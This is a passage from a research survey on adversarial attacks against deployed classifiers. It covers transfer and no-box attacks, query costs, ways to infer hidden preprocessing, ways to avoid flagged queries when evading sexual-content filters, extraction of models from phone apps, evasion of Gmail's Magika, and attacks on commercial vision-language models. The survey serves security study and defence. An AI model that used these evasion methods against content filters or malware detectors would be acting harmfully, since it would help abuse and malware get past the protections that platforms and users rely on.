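3. At each step, the attacker also adds the small disturbances to both pictures that most increase the difference between the responses, and looks for a change that works in spite of them.

The third step allows for the fact that the surrogate's early layers only approximate the target's.

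With a budget of 0.1, the attack lowered the average accuracy of seven targets from 66.99% to 17.37%. Attacking the same surrogate through its final output lowered accuracy only to 50.31%, and attacking the early layers without the third step lowered it to 26.69%. When Sun and colleagues trained the surrogate on the 1,000 pictures without labels, the attack worked almost as well, lowering accuracy to 18.08%.

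Sun and colleagues state that their success rate is only about 3% lower than with the complete training data. This holds when both attacks use the same basic method, which reduced the targets' accuracy to 14.25% with a surrogate trained on all the data. Compared with the best attack on that surrogate, which reduced accuracy to 9.74%, the gap is closer to eight percentage points.

Sun and colleagues also report doing better than Li and colleagues, but the two averages are not comparable because the groups used different pictures. Sun and colleagues list Li and colleagues' attack as leaving an average accuracy of 29.29%, and the individual figures they list match those in Li and colleagues' own paper almost exactly. One target, SENet, got only 51.28% of the unaltered pictures right in Sun and colleagues' tests, but was still right 87.00% of the time after the weakest attack in Li and colleagues'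 tests.

Training the surrogate on more data did not help against every target. Sun and colleagues also attacked a network trained on adversarial examples, which labelled 55.62% of unaltered pictures correctly. Attacks made with the surrogate trained on 1,000 pictures reduced this to 29.13%, but those made with the surrogate trained on the full set reduced it only to 48.11%. They do not determine why. The full surrogate may have led the attacker to weaknesses that the defence had removed.

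In both studies, the pictures came from ImageNet's validation set, which its creators assembled the same way as the training set. The attacker thus knew what kinds of objects the target recognised and had typical pictures of them. By Sun and colleagues' definition, the attacker in a no-box attack has some samples that the target is likely to label correctly.

### Neither a model nor data

Zhang and colleagues describe a frequency-manipulation attack, like the one that Suya and colleagues singled out. It replaces some of a picture's fine detail with the detail of a simple drawing. The attacker draws a set of concentric circles with ordinary plotting software and repeats it in a grid. The attack then blurs the photograph, which removes its fine detail, and adds the fine detail of the drawing:

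altered picture = blurred photograph + (drawing − blurred drawing)

Finally, it limits the change to each pixel to the budget.

Four neighbouring pixels with brightnesses 0.52, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.48 form a faint texture. Blurring turns them all into 0.50. Adding the drawing's detail of +0.06, +0.06, −0.06 and −0.06 then gives 0.56, 0.56, 0.44 and 0.44. No pixel has changed by more than 0.08, but a different texture has replaced the original. A person still recognises the object from its overall shape, but a network that relies heavily on texture may not.

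Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet pictures that all the target networks had labelled correctly, so natural errors did not count. With a budget of 0.1, the ten targets mislabelled 98.13% of the altered pictures on average. With a budget of 0.063, they mislabelled 88.67%, almost the same as the 88.84% achieved by the best transfer attack in the comparison, which used a surrogate trained on the target's data. The same drawing, adjusted only to fit larger pictures, also fooled the bird, car and aircraft classifiers 38.85% of the time with a budget of 0.039.

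Zhang and colleagues used feedback from the targets to design the drawing. They compared circles, squares and rhombuses, and varied their number and size, on the same ten networks they reported results for. This probably did not inflate the results much. Success barely changed once the grid had at least four rows and columns and each drawing had more than eight circles, and they made these choices without using the bird, car and aircraft classifiers.

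The experiments used larger circles against defended networks, because earlier work had found coarse patterns more effective there. An attacker who did this would need to know or guess that the target had a defence. Three networks trained on adversarial examples from several models mislabelled at most 3.11% of unaltered pictures, but between 47.72% and 61.86% of altered ones. On three others with stronger defences, the average error rate rose only from about 12% to 17%.

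Co and colleagues used procedural noise, which film-makers and game designers generate to imitate natural textures. They took one type, Perlin noise, which blends random values into a smooth pattern, and turned the pattern into wavy bands. Four numbers control how the bands look, and the attacker can add the same bands to every picture.

They made 1,000 patterns of each type and tested them on 5,000 pictures with a budget of 0.063. The network Inception-v3 had an error rate of 22.3% on the unaltered pictures, and random noise of the same strength raised this only to about 27%:

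| Type of noise | Worst pattern | Median pattern | Best pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor, made of many small striped patches | 24.7% | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin | 26.4% | 57.7% | 73.2% |

The median column is the fairest estimate for an attacker without queries, who would have to pick a pattern blindly. The median Perlin pattern broke at least 35.4 of every 77.7 correct classifications, or 46%, even assuming that every picture the model already got wrong stayed wrong. The pattern also did far better than random noise, so the attack meets both conditions for success proposed earlier. Co and colleagues also report rates of up to 98.3%, but a picture counts as a success in those figures if any of the 1,000 patterns fools the target, and an attacker would need queries to find out which one did.

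An attacker with a surrogate could use it to choose a pattern, because patterns that worked well on one network usually worked well on others. One Perlin pattern caused error rates between 45.9% and 86.7% on five networks, with the lowest rate on a network trained on adversarial examples.

These attackers know only that the target takes images, and they assume that it recognises natural objects partly by texture. Researchers learned this by studying networks from the inside, and Zhang and colleagues chose their approach after examining the early layers of a public network. Somebody therefore needed white-box access to some image classifier, although the person who later adds the circles to a photograph only needs to know the method.

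### Whether an attacker can predict transfer

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that these average rates exaggerate the danger because some attackers get only one attempt and need it to succeed. Their example is a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low. Such an attacker needs to know whether a particular adversarial example will fool a particular target.

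Katzir and Elovici trained 101 networks of the same design on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, changing only the random numbers that training started from. They used one network as the surrogate and made 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 pictures. On average, an example fooled 36 of the other 100 networks. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the average was only 8.

Katzir and Elovici then made a matching set of examples on a second surrogate. The two versions of an example had the same result on a target in 80% of cases, but often because neither version worked. When they left out the examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%. They conclude that predicting transfer is practically impossible without the target's parameters, even for an attacker who knows the target's design and training data.

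An attack can have a high average success rate even when the attacker cannot predict which pictures will work. If it transfers 85% of the time, an attacker who sends out 1,000 pictures can expect about 850 to succeed. That is enough for the scatterer described earlier, but not for the traveller at the airport, who needs one particular picture to work.

The choice of attack also explains part of the difference. Katzir and Elovici used a method that leaves each example very close to the surrogate's boundary between two labels. If the target's boundary lies slightly further away, the example fails. Most of the attacks with high success rates change the picture as much as the budget allows, which usually takes it well past the surrogate's boundary. Katzir and Elovici did not test whether the results of these attacks are easier to predict.

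Their own figures also suggest that prediction may be easier than they claim, though this inference is not theirs. For each CIFAR-10 example, they calculated the share of targets that it fooled. These shares had an average of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.45. With that average, the largest possible standard deviation is

√(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48,

which would occur if every example fooled either all of the targets or none. A value of 0.45 means that most examples came close to one of these extremes. An attacker who knew the target's design and training data could therefore train several more networks, test each example on them, and use only those that fooled nearly all. Katzir and Elovici did not try this. Their comparison of two surrogates used different examples for each, so it did not measure how well one example's results on some networks predict its result on another.

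Such a rehearsal requires networks similar to the target. In a final experiment, Katzir and Elovici tested their digit examples on random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. The average success rate was 74%, compared with 8% for neural networks, but an example's success on one type of classifier was only weakly correlated with its success on the other (0.24). An attacker who does not know the target's type may thus achieve a high average success rate and still be unable to tell which examples will work.

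## Tests and measurements on deployed systems

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the target model themselves. They knew its labels, the image size it accepts and usually the dataset behind it, even if the simulated attacker did not. Papernot and colleagues attacked hosted models, but they had trained those models on their own data. Someone attacking a company's classifier starts without most of this information, and may also have to pay for queries and avoid losing the account used to send them.

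### Early attacks on Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked Clarifai, a company that sells image labelling. They did not know what kind of model it used, what data the model was trained on or which labels it could return, and they made no queries to build a surrogate. Clarifai's labels were quite different from ImageNet's. For a photograph of a pug, it returned "pug", "friendship", "adorable", "purebred" and "sit".

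Liu and colleagues made the adversarial examples on public ImageNet networks, choosing a specific wrong label as the target for each picture. Examples made on a single network got another network to give the target label at most 4% of the time. The researchers therefore altered each picture to raise the average score that four networks gave the target label. A fifth network then gave these pictures the target label between 11% and 46% of the time, depending on which network they had left out.

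They then sent Clarifai 100 unaltered pictures, which it labelled correctly in their judgement, followed by the altered ones:

| How they made the examples | Labels irrelevant to the picture | Labels close to the wanted one |
|---|---|---|
| On one network, VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| On four networks together | 76% | 18% |

For example, Liu and colleagues altered the pug image so that the four networks classified it as a sea lion, and Clarifai returned "sea seal" and "ocean". Most of the examples meant to produce any wrong label also worked, but the paper gives no percentage for these.

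Liu and colleagues had to judge by eye whether a label was irrelevant or close because the two sets of labels did not match. The perturbations were also large, changing a typical pixel by about 24 of 255 brightness steps in the examples made on VGG-16 and about 31 in those made on four networks. The larger change may account for some of the improvement. Liu and colleagues do not report testing Clarifai with random noise of the same strength, but such noise never produced the target label on their own networks, so fragility alone is unlikely to explain the 18%.

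Ilyas and colleagues used queries to attack Google Cloud Vision, another image-labelling service. Google published no list of labels, and the service returned a different number of them for each query, with scores that did not behave like probabilities. Using the method described earlier for incomplete scores, they gradually changed a photograph of a dog into a picture of skiers. With a budget of 0.1, the service still labelled the final picture "dog", with a score of 91%. None of the nine labels shown mentioned skiing any more, though "snow" and "winter" remained. The attacker did not need the full list of labels because the attack could start from a single photograph with the wanted label.

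This was a single demonstration. The success rates and query counts given earlier for this method were measured on the researchers' own copy of Inception-v3, and they published none for Google's service. Their group, labsix, did invite readers in its announcement, *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), to download the pictures and try them on Google's public demonstration page.

### What simulated attacks left out

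Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, argue that simulations had made query attacks look too effective. A later revision extends the criticism to attacks published as recently as 2025. Researchers usually attack a model on their own computer and add the perturbation directly to the network's input, but a customer of a cloud service has to upload an image file, which the service decodes and resizes.

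The simulated attacker therefore already knows the model's input size. Most photographs are larger than the input, so an attacker who works on the original photograph has many more pixels to search. The simulation also skips image encoding. Google Cloud Vision, for instance, accepts JPEG files, and JPEG compression discards fine detail that may include part of the perturbation. Some simulated attacks send brightness values below 0 or above 255, which no image file can contain.

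Wu and colleagues ran three attacks on a local model and again through an online interface. They used 1,000 pictures, one for each ImageNet label, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per picture. SimBA, the simplest attack, succeeded only about 5% of the time in both settings. Square Attack succeeded less often through the interface, and the Bandits Attack, which estimates gradients, did much worse. When a service shrinks a picture, it may ignore many of the original pixels, so changing one of them doesn't affect the answer.

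The paper describes the targets as "cloud APIs" but names no commercial service that the researchers attacked. The only service it describes in any detail is DeepAPI, which Wu and colleagues built to run three public networks, so DeepAPI was probably the target. The results are good evidence that a realistic interface makes attacks harder, but they don't measure how well any company's classifier resists attack.

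Wu and colleagues put the price of a commercial service at about $1 per 1,000 queries and its response time at 0.5 to 2 seconds. An attack that uses its full budget on one picture would therefore cost

1,000 queries × $0.001 = $1

and take

1,000 × 0.5 s ≈ 8 minutes to 1,000 × 2 s ≈ 33 minutes.

The whole experiment would have cost $1,000 per attack and taken 6 to 23 days with one query at a time, which helps explain why researchers prefer their own computers. An attacker who needs only one picture would spend very little. Even at SimBA's 5% success rate, each success would cost about $20 and take 3 to 11 hours, provided that any of 20 pictures would do. Sending queries for several pictures at once would reduce the time.

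The number of queries matters much more. At the same price and speed, the median attack by Ilyas and colleagues on their own network would cost about $12 and take 2 to 6 hours if the service returned all the scores. If it returned only labels, their method would cost $2,700 and take 16 to 63 days. Newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries, so withholding scores no longer guarantees that an attack will be this expensive.

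Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) looked at compression more closely in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, also using a public network, ResNet152V2, as a stand-in for a commercial service. They made 150 adversarial examples with each of four attacks, all turning "cat" into "dog" with a budget of 0.1, and then compressed them as JPEGs. They counted an example as surviving if its confidence fell by less than 0.05. By this strict measure, 18.67% of the examples from their own attack, ECLIPSE, survived, compared with 15.33% for Square Attack, 2.00% for SimBA and 1.33% for a variant of SimBA.

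In their conclusion, they report a much higher success rate of 89% for ECLIPSE, but this is the share of examples that lost less than 0.3 in confidence. The attack stops as soon as the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so an example could lose less than 0.3 and still lose the "dog" label.

ECLIPSE has an advantage because it blurs its estimate of the gradient, which produces coarser changes that JPEG compression is less likely to remove. Without blurring, only 0.67% of the examples survived. The attack took a median of 8,125 queries, which would cost about $8 at the price above.

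Panebianco and colleagues compressed the pictures only after the attack finished. An attacker who sends JPEG files from the start sees the effect of compression in every answer and can discard changes that don't survive it. The low survival rates therefore apply mainly to attackers who don't prepare for compression.

### Preprocessing that the attacker cannot see

A service may also resize, crop or compress a picture before passing it to the model. The model's place in this processing pipeline is one of the four senses of location, and it can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2022), Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know about the preprocessing.

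Suppose a service accepts pictures of 256 × 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224 × 224. About 23% of the pixels never reach the model, and an attacker who doesn't know this wastes part of every perturbation on the border. Resizing can discard even more. A service that shrinks a picture from 1,024 × 1,024 to 224 × 224 by picking individual pixels keeps only about one in 21.

The table gives the average size of the perturbation that HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, needed to make an ImageNet network output any wrong label. Size is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so smaller numbers are better for the attacker.

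| Preprocessing | Attacker doesn't know it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels by picking pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels by blending neighbours | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 9.2 | 1.5 |

In tests of another attack, the perturbations stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries. Even with more queries, an attacker who ignored the preprocessing never got them as small as an attacker who knew it.

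The attacker can find out what the preprocessing is, however. Sitawarin and colleagues' method works by testing guesses:

1. The attacker finds two pictures that get different labels although they differ by only one brightness step in one pixel. This takes about 40 queries of repeated halving. Both pictures are now so close to the boundary that almost any further change is likely to alter at least one of the labels.
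2. The attacker guesses the preprocessing, for example "the service crops to 224 pixels".
3. The attacker changes both pictures in a way that this preprocessing would erase, such as repainting the border.
4. If the guess is right, the model receives exactly what it received before, so both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, the changes reach the model and one of the labels will probably change. The attacker repeats the test to rule out luck.

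Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on models that other people had published on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and lets visitors query them. They chose the site because most models there come with a description of their preprocessing, so they could check their answers. Finding the crop took 52 queries on average, and finding the JPEG setting took 70. Finding the resizing took 632 when the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but only about 49 when the attacker tried common settings first. At $1 per 1,000 queries, even the slowest search costs less than a dollar, and the attacker can reuse the result for every later picture.

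The method requires a list of candidate preprocessing settings that includes the correct one. Anyone familiar with the field could write such a list for an ordinary image classifier, since developers reuse a few standard settings. Secret, unusual preprocessing would be harder to identify.

### Queries that get flagged

A price of $1 per 1,000 queries assumes that the service doesn't mind what the customer sends. A filter for malware or sexual images exists to catch certain inputs, and an attacker who tests attempts on it will often get caught. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore propose counting two costs:

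total cost = all queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged

Here c₀ is the ordinary cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost when the filter flags the input, for example because the platform suspends the account. An estimate based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter puts c_flagged at a thousand to ten thousand times c₀. Facebook, for instance, lets users upload 1,000 photographs to one album but restricts an account for a day after seven violations.

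Existing label-only attacks do little to avoid being flagged. In tests on an ImageNet network, with the picture's original label standing in for "forbidden", 50% to 84% of their queries would have been flagged.

The flagged queries come from the way these attacks measure distance. They use binary search to find how much they can shrink a perturbation before the filter catches the picture. With about 1,000 possible positions, this takes 10 queries, perhaps five of them flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues instead start from a heavily altered picture that passes the filter and move towards the original in small steps, stopping at the first flagged query. This can take up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged.

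They tested the idea on a commercial detector of sexual images, which they do not name, using 200 pictures. Their starting point was RayS, an attack that searches for a pattern of pluses and minuses in the way described earlier. The goal was a median perturbation of about 0.125 per pixel:

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Modified RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

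The last column assumes one account for every seven flagged queries. If a flagged query costs a thousand times as much as an ordinary one, the modified attack costs less than half as much as the original, even though it sends more queries.

Flagged queries to the detector carried no penalty, because its customers buy it to check such pictures. The numbers of accounts are therefore estimates for a platform with Facebook's rules. The perturbations were visible, but the content of the pictures remained recognisable. Debenedetti and colleagues found this detector much harder to evade than their laboratory models. They suspect this was because they had to send ordinary image files, whose brightness steps are much coarser than those the attack normally uses.

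Prior knowledge is more valuable when queries can be flagged. An attacker with a good surrogate can prepare a picture without querying the filter, so only the final attempt risks a flag. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can test as often as they like.

### Models inside phones

Many phone apps contain their own classifiers so they can work without a connection or keep users' pictures private. Anyone who installs such an app receives a copy of the model. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all.

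Encryption often failed to protect the rest. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so Sun and colleagues ran the apps and copied the decrypted models from the phone's memory. They report that this worked for 66% of the apps with protected models, presumably counting only those they could test. They deliberately used simple techniques to represent a moderately skilled attacker. Developers also buy models from the same suppliers, and the 18 different models that Sun and colleagues extracted appeared in 347 apps, including ones that recognise faces, read bank cards or detect malware.

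Later studies found the same problem on a larger scale. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. An attacker who has a model file must also know how to feed it inputs and read its outputs. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a tool called DeMistify automates this step and ran 82.73% of the models it was tried on.

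In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems, most of them taken from system images that Apple distributes publicly. They found unencrypted parameters in 368 of the files and also converted 155 compiled models into a form that standard software can run.

One of the models sorts text messages. Agyemang and colleagues inserted zero-width spaces, which are invisible on the screen, and changed the label of 13 out of 20 messages in the model's Indian English version. They changed 14 out of 20 in the US English version, but there they used a substitute for the step that converts words into numbers, because they had not worked out how the phone does it. An attacker can therefore have a model's parameters and still lack part of its preprocessing.

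The same filter labelled eight or nine out of ten phishing messages "transactional" before anyone altered them. These are natural errors, so a fraudster can benefit from them without an adversarial example. The study measured only the model's labels, so it is unclear where the messages would have appeared in a user's inbox. Apple declined the researchers' three reports, which concerned a crash and leaks of internal information, saying none of them crossed a security boundary.

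Running a model on users' devices can thus turn a black-box problem into a white-box one. The attacker has to know which product the victim uses, but doesn't need to find or touch the victim's phone. They can work on a phone of their own, because phones with the same software usually have the same file. All 22 machine-learning models from the iPad that Agyemang and colleagues could compare in one standard format were identical to the iPhone versions.

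### A public model inside Gmail

An attacker can also get white-box access to a model that a company runs on its own servers, if the company has published the model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a classifier that Gmail uses to identify an attachment's file type so that it can send the file to a suitable malware scanner. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

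Google had released Magika to the public, and Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, hypothesised that Gmail used the same version. They confirmed this by sending a few files through Gmail and comparing the results, so they could compute gradients on the public copy. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers changed bytes there that do not affect how the file works, such as those in comments. For seven common file types, changing 13 bytes was enough to evade Magika in 90% of cases.

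With Gmail's permission, they emailed a malicious PDF altered in this way to another of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. They first had to remove ".pdf" from the filename, because Gmail appears to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner without running Magika. Knowing every parameter of the classifier would not have helped an attacker who didn't know about this rule.

The researchers then tested what would happen if Gmail used a private version instead. They assumed an attacker who knows the design and training code and has similar data, which is a gray-box attacker under NIST's definition. With ten bytes changed, examples made on one surrogate worked 35% of the time, compared with 90% for the white-box attack. Training more surrogates brought the success rate close to that of the white-box attack.

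Secretly changing which parts of the file the model reads also helped at first, but an attacker who trained thousands of surrogates, each reading different parts, could again succeed more than 90% of the time. An attacker could save work by sending test files with shifted contents to learn which parts the private model reads.

Their final defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the model, using one round of the AES cipher. An attacker with 512 surrogates trained with other keys succeeded only 20% of the time, even after changing 50 bytes. Google has since added this defence to Gmail. Like AES, it depends on keeping the key secret, not the design. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker who queries the target directly still does better than one who relies on transfer, so defenders using the key still need to watch for suspicious queries.

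### Commercial vision-language models

Recent tests on commercial systems mostly target vision-language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, which answer questions about pictures in words. These models are not strictly classifiers because they have no fixed list of labels, so researchers count an attack as successful if the answer describes something other than what the picture shows, or matches a description the attacker chose. The attackers usually make the altered pictures on public models that match images with text, and rely on transfer.

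*ADVEDM* (2025) attacked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 with 100 photographs, using four such surrogates and a budget of 0.063. The success rates of its two attacks were about 20% and 30% lower than when the attacker had partial knowledge of the target. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) tried to remove the peculiarities of a single surrogate from the perturbation. This raised the rate of badly fitting captions by 15 percentage points on Claude 3.5, to 67.71%, and by about nine points on GPT-4o, to 67.46%.

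Two papers from 2026 tested the same attack on older and newer models. *DarkLLM* (2026) includes results for an earlier method, M-Attack, which tries to make the model describe something the attacker has chosen. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) ran another earlier method, SGA, on 1,000 pairs of pictures and texts and asked each model whether the two matched. The percentages are success rates:

| Model | M-Attack | SGA |
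|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 mini | not tested | 68.57% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | not tested | 69.01% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 47.44% |
| GPT-5 nano | not tested | 32.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | not tested |

The two columns measure different things, but both attacks succeeded less often on the GPT-5 models than on earlier GPT models, and M-Attack succeeded less often on Gemini 3 Flash than on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *On Success and Simplicity* concludes that the GPT-5 series is more robust. The newer models may also resemble the surrogates less, which is how *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) explains the generally weaker transfer to commercial models. If so, attackers with better surrogates could recover some of the lost success. *Grounding-Driven Attack* improved its results on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and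 GPT-5.4 by randomly varying the picture during the attack and by combining several surrogates, as Liu and colleagues had done against Clarifai ten years earlier.

Attackers can still fool more recent models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) uploaded altered pictures through the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are selected examples, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they work.

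## Reported attacks and what the attackers knew

Researchers who test a deployed system can report exactly what they knew about it, but criminals rarely do, so investigators have to infer what criminals knew from the altered inputs, logs and occasionally court cases. The criminal attacks documented so far mostly relied on simple, visible tricks and seem to have required little knowledge of the classifier.

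### Altered pictures in illicit advertising

In 2018, people advertising pornography, gambling and similar products posted explicit pictures on two Chinese platforms that prohibit them, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. Each picture included a contact, such as a link or a QR code, and had been altered in ways that made the picture harder for an automatic filter to recognise. For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected about four million pictures from the two platforms and found 4,353 of this kind. Their search tool looked for text or a QR code, then located the people in the picture and checked each person separately for explicit content. This worked because the advertisers had to leave enough visible to interest customers.

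The advertisers made visible changes to the pictures. They added random noise to 48.9%, partly covered 34.8%, rotated 24.9% and blurred 19.0%, sometimes combining these methods. Yuan and colleagues ran the pictures through detectors from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. The best detector caught 39.7% and the worst caught 28.5%, while all four missed 35.6%.

These figures overstate how well the alterations worked, because Yuan and colleagues left out any picture that all four detectors caught. They also did not establish which filters the platforms used. Their second test is better evidence that the alterations cause errors. They applied five types of alteration to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures, and each type, at suitable strengths, made the pictures harder for Google's and Yahoo's detectors to recognise.

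Random noise cannot meet the second condition for success proposed earlier, that an attack should do better than random changes of the same size. This didn't matter to the advertisers, who only needed their pictures to remain recognisable to customers. They therefore had a far larger perturbation budget than researchers usually allow, and an attacker with that much room may not need to know which changes the classifier is sensitive to.

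Yuan and colleagues inferred what the advertisers knew about the filters from the pictures. They looked for nearly invisible perturbations, the usual sign of an attack that uses gradients, and found no such picture that got past all four detectors. To test their tool, they made 200 such pictures with a white-box attack on Yahoo's detector, and the tool found 196. They conclude that the advertisers probably used a fixed set of alterations and no gradients, even though anyone could have computed gradients on Yahoo's detector, which was published in 2017.

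However, Yuan and colleagues looked only for pictures that fooled all four detectors, so their search would have missed any picture that was made to fool one detector and didn't fool the other three.

The advertisers probably tested some of their work. A common open-source scanner failed on 595 of 1,430 QR codes that still worked in WeChat, a popular Chinese messaging app. An advertiser could check this with a phone.

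Advertisers also got feedback from the platforms, because they could see which pictures stayed online. The largest campaign used 1,325 pictures and 1,314 accounts over three months, and 1,238 of the pictures were variants of a single image. The advertisers may have been learning from deletions, or they may just have posted as much as they could. The attack worked for long enough to reach viewers, but by the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 89% of the Tieba accounts involved, while 85% of the Weibo accounts were still active.

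### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

A phishing page imitates a real company's website to steal passwords. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated how phishers evade classifiers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand.

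The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A classifier can be unsure about such a page even without an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small part of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 pages that the researchers call "evasive".

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, includes the same case in *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue of attacks on AI systems that it maintains. According to MITRE, the phishers seem to have altered company logos by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues write that such tricks can evade real machine-learning systems. In MITRE's account, the pages got past the model for detecting imitations of known brands, but other parts of the detector flagged them.

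To think of altering a logo to evade detection, a phisher needs to know only that a detector might look for the logo. It is a guess that these phishers were trying to evade detection, since nobody questioned them and some of the altered logos may just have been clumsy copies.

The sample also omits any page that the detector confidently labelled harmless, because those pages never reached the experts. Many of the attacks described earlier push an input well past the boundary between two labels, so a successful attack of that type would be missing from the 9,000. So while the sample is good evidence that simple tricks give a real detector trouble, it is weak evidence that nobody uses gradients.

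Apruzzese and colleagues make a weaker claim than their title suggests. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers classifiers that detect computer network intrusions, still cites their 2023 work for the absence of any concrete evidence that intruders have used gradients. It argues that the most practical attacks in this field are blind changes, which need neither knowledge of the model nor queries. The citation adds no new evidence, but the 2026 paper presumably would not have cited the work for this point if there were a well-known counterexample.

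### Expertise in place of queries

A contest shows more clearly what skilled people can do with little access, because the organisers control that access. In a 2021 competition, teams altered phishing pages to evade a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winning team used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608, and that both relied only on their subject expertise.

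At the price given earlier for image services, $1 per 1,000 queries, the third-placed team's extra queries would cost about 29 cents. That team was the first to submit its solution, and the winners were the last. If that reflects how long each team worked, the extra queries saved far more in labour than they cost. Real attackers whose time costs money might well choose to send more queries.

A spammer on Facebook gets less useful feedback than the contestants did. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence as a series of layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision depends on several layers and comes with a delay. A spammer whose post disappears would have trouble telling which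 layer caught it, or whether a classifier was involved. Knowing every parameter of one model would not be enough, because the spam has to pass every layer.

### Demonstrations and crimes in MITRE's catalogue

The July 2026 version of the catalogue contains 68 case studies. MITRE labels 50 of them exercises, which are mostly demonstrations by researchers, and 18 incidents. In the five exercises below, the testers all evaded their target, but they started from very different knowledge:

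| Target | What the testers had | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| An internal Microsoft Azure service, 2020 | The model and its training data | Entered the network through a valid account and copied them |
| Cylance's malware detector, 2019 | The product and details of how it scored files | Switched on detailed logging, and read patents and public talks |
| Kaspersky's malware detector, 2021 | The features and the detector's labels | Took apart the software on the user's computer that extracts the features |
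| Proofpoint's email filter, 2019 | Scores for emails they had sent | Read the scores in the email headers |
| Palo Alto Networks' detector of suspicious web addresses, 2020 | A public model for the same task | Obtained it from public sources |

Microsoft's testers used conventional hacking to steal the model, which turned a black-box problem into a white-box one. They then prepared adversarial examples offline and tested them on the live service. The Proofpoint testers used much the same method as Papernot and colleagues. They trained a copy of the filter on its scores, then studied the copy to learn which words led to favourable scores.

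Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of their company's own cloud models, treating it as hidden, and most of their altered malware files evaded it. According to MITRE's summary, knowledge of the features is enough for an attack, which would fit Biggio and Roli's emphasis on features. But the researchers also used the product to label a collection of files and trained a surrogate on those labels, so they relied on queries as well.

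The Cylance testers discovered that the product had a second model whose favourable verdicts overrode those of the main classifier. They combined malware with material from files the product treated as safe, so the second model cleared it regardless of the main classifier's verdict. An attacker who knew only the main classifier would have missed this weakness.

The Palo Alto Networks team needed the least access. Some malware contacts its controllers through web addresses generated by a program, and defenders use classifiers to recognise these addresses. The public classifier caught more than 70% of the addresses from each of 16 malware families. After one small, generic change to each address, it caught less than 25% for every family. MITRE reports that the same change evades most machine-learning detectors of this kind, so an attacker could use it without knowing which detector a victim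 has.

We know what these attackers knew because they described their own work. Their success does not show that criminals have used the same methods.

Two of the incidents were frauds against face verification. Starting in 2018, two people in China gained access to a local tax system by showing a face recognition service videos made from other people's photographs. They collected $77 million through false invoices. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man in the United States filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, using forged driving licences that showed him in various wigs. He wore the matching wig in each accompanying selfie. He received at least $3.4 million.

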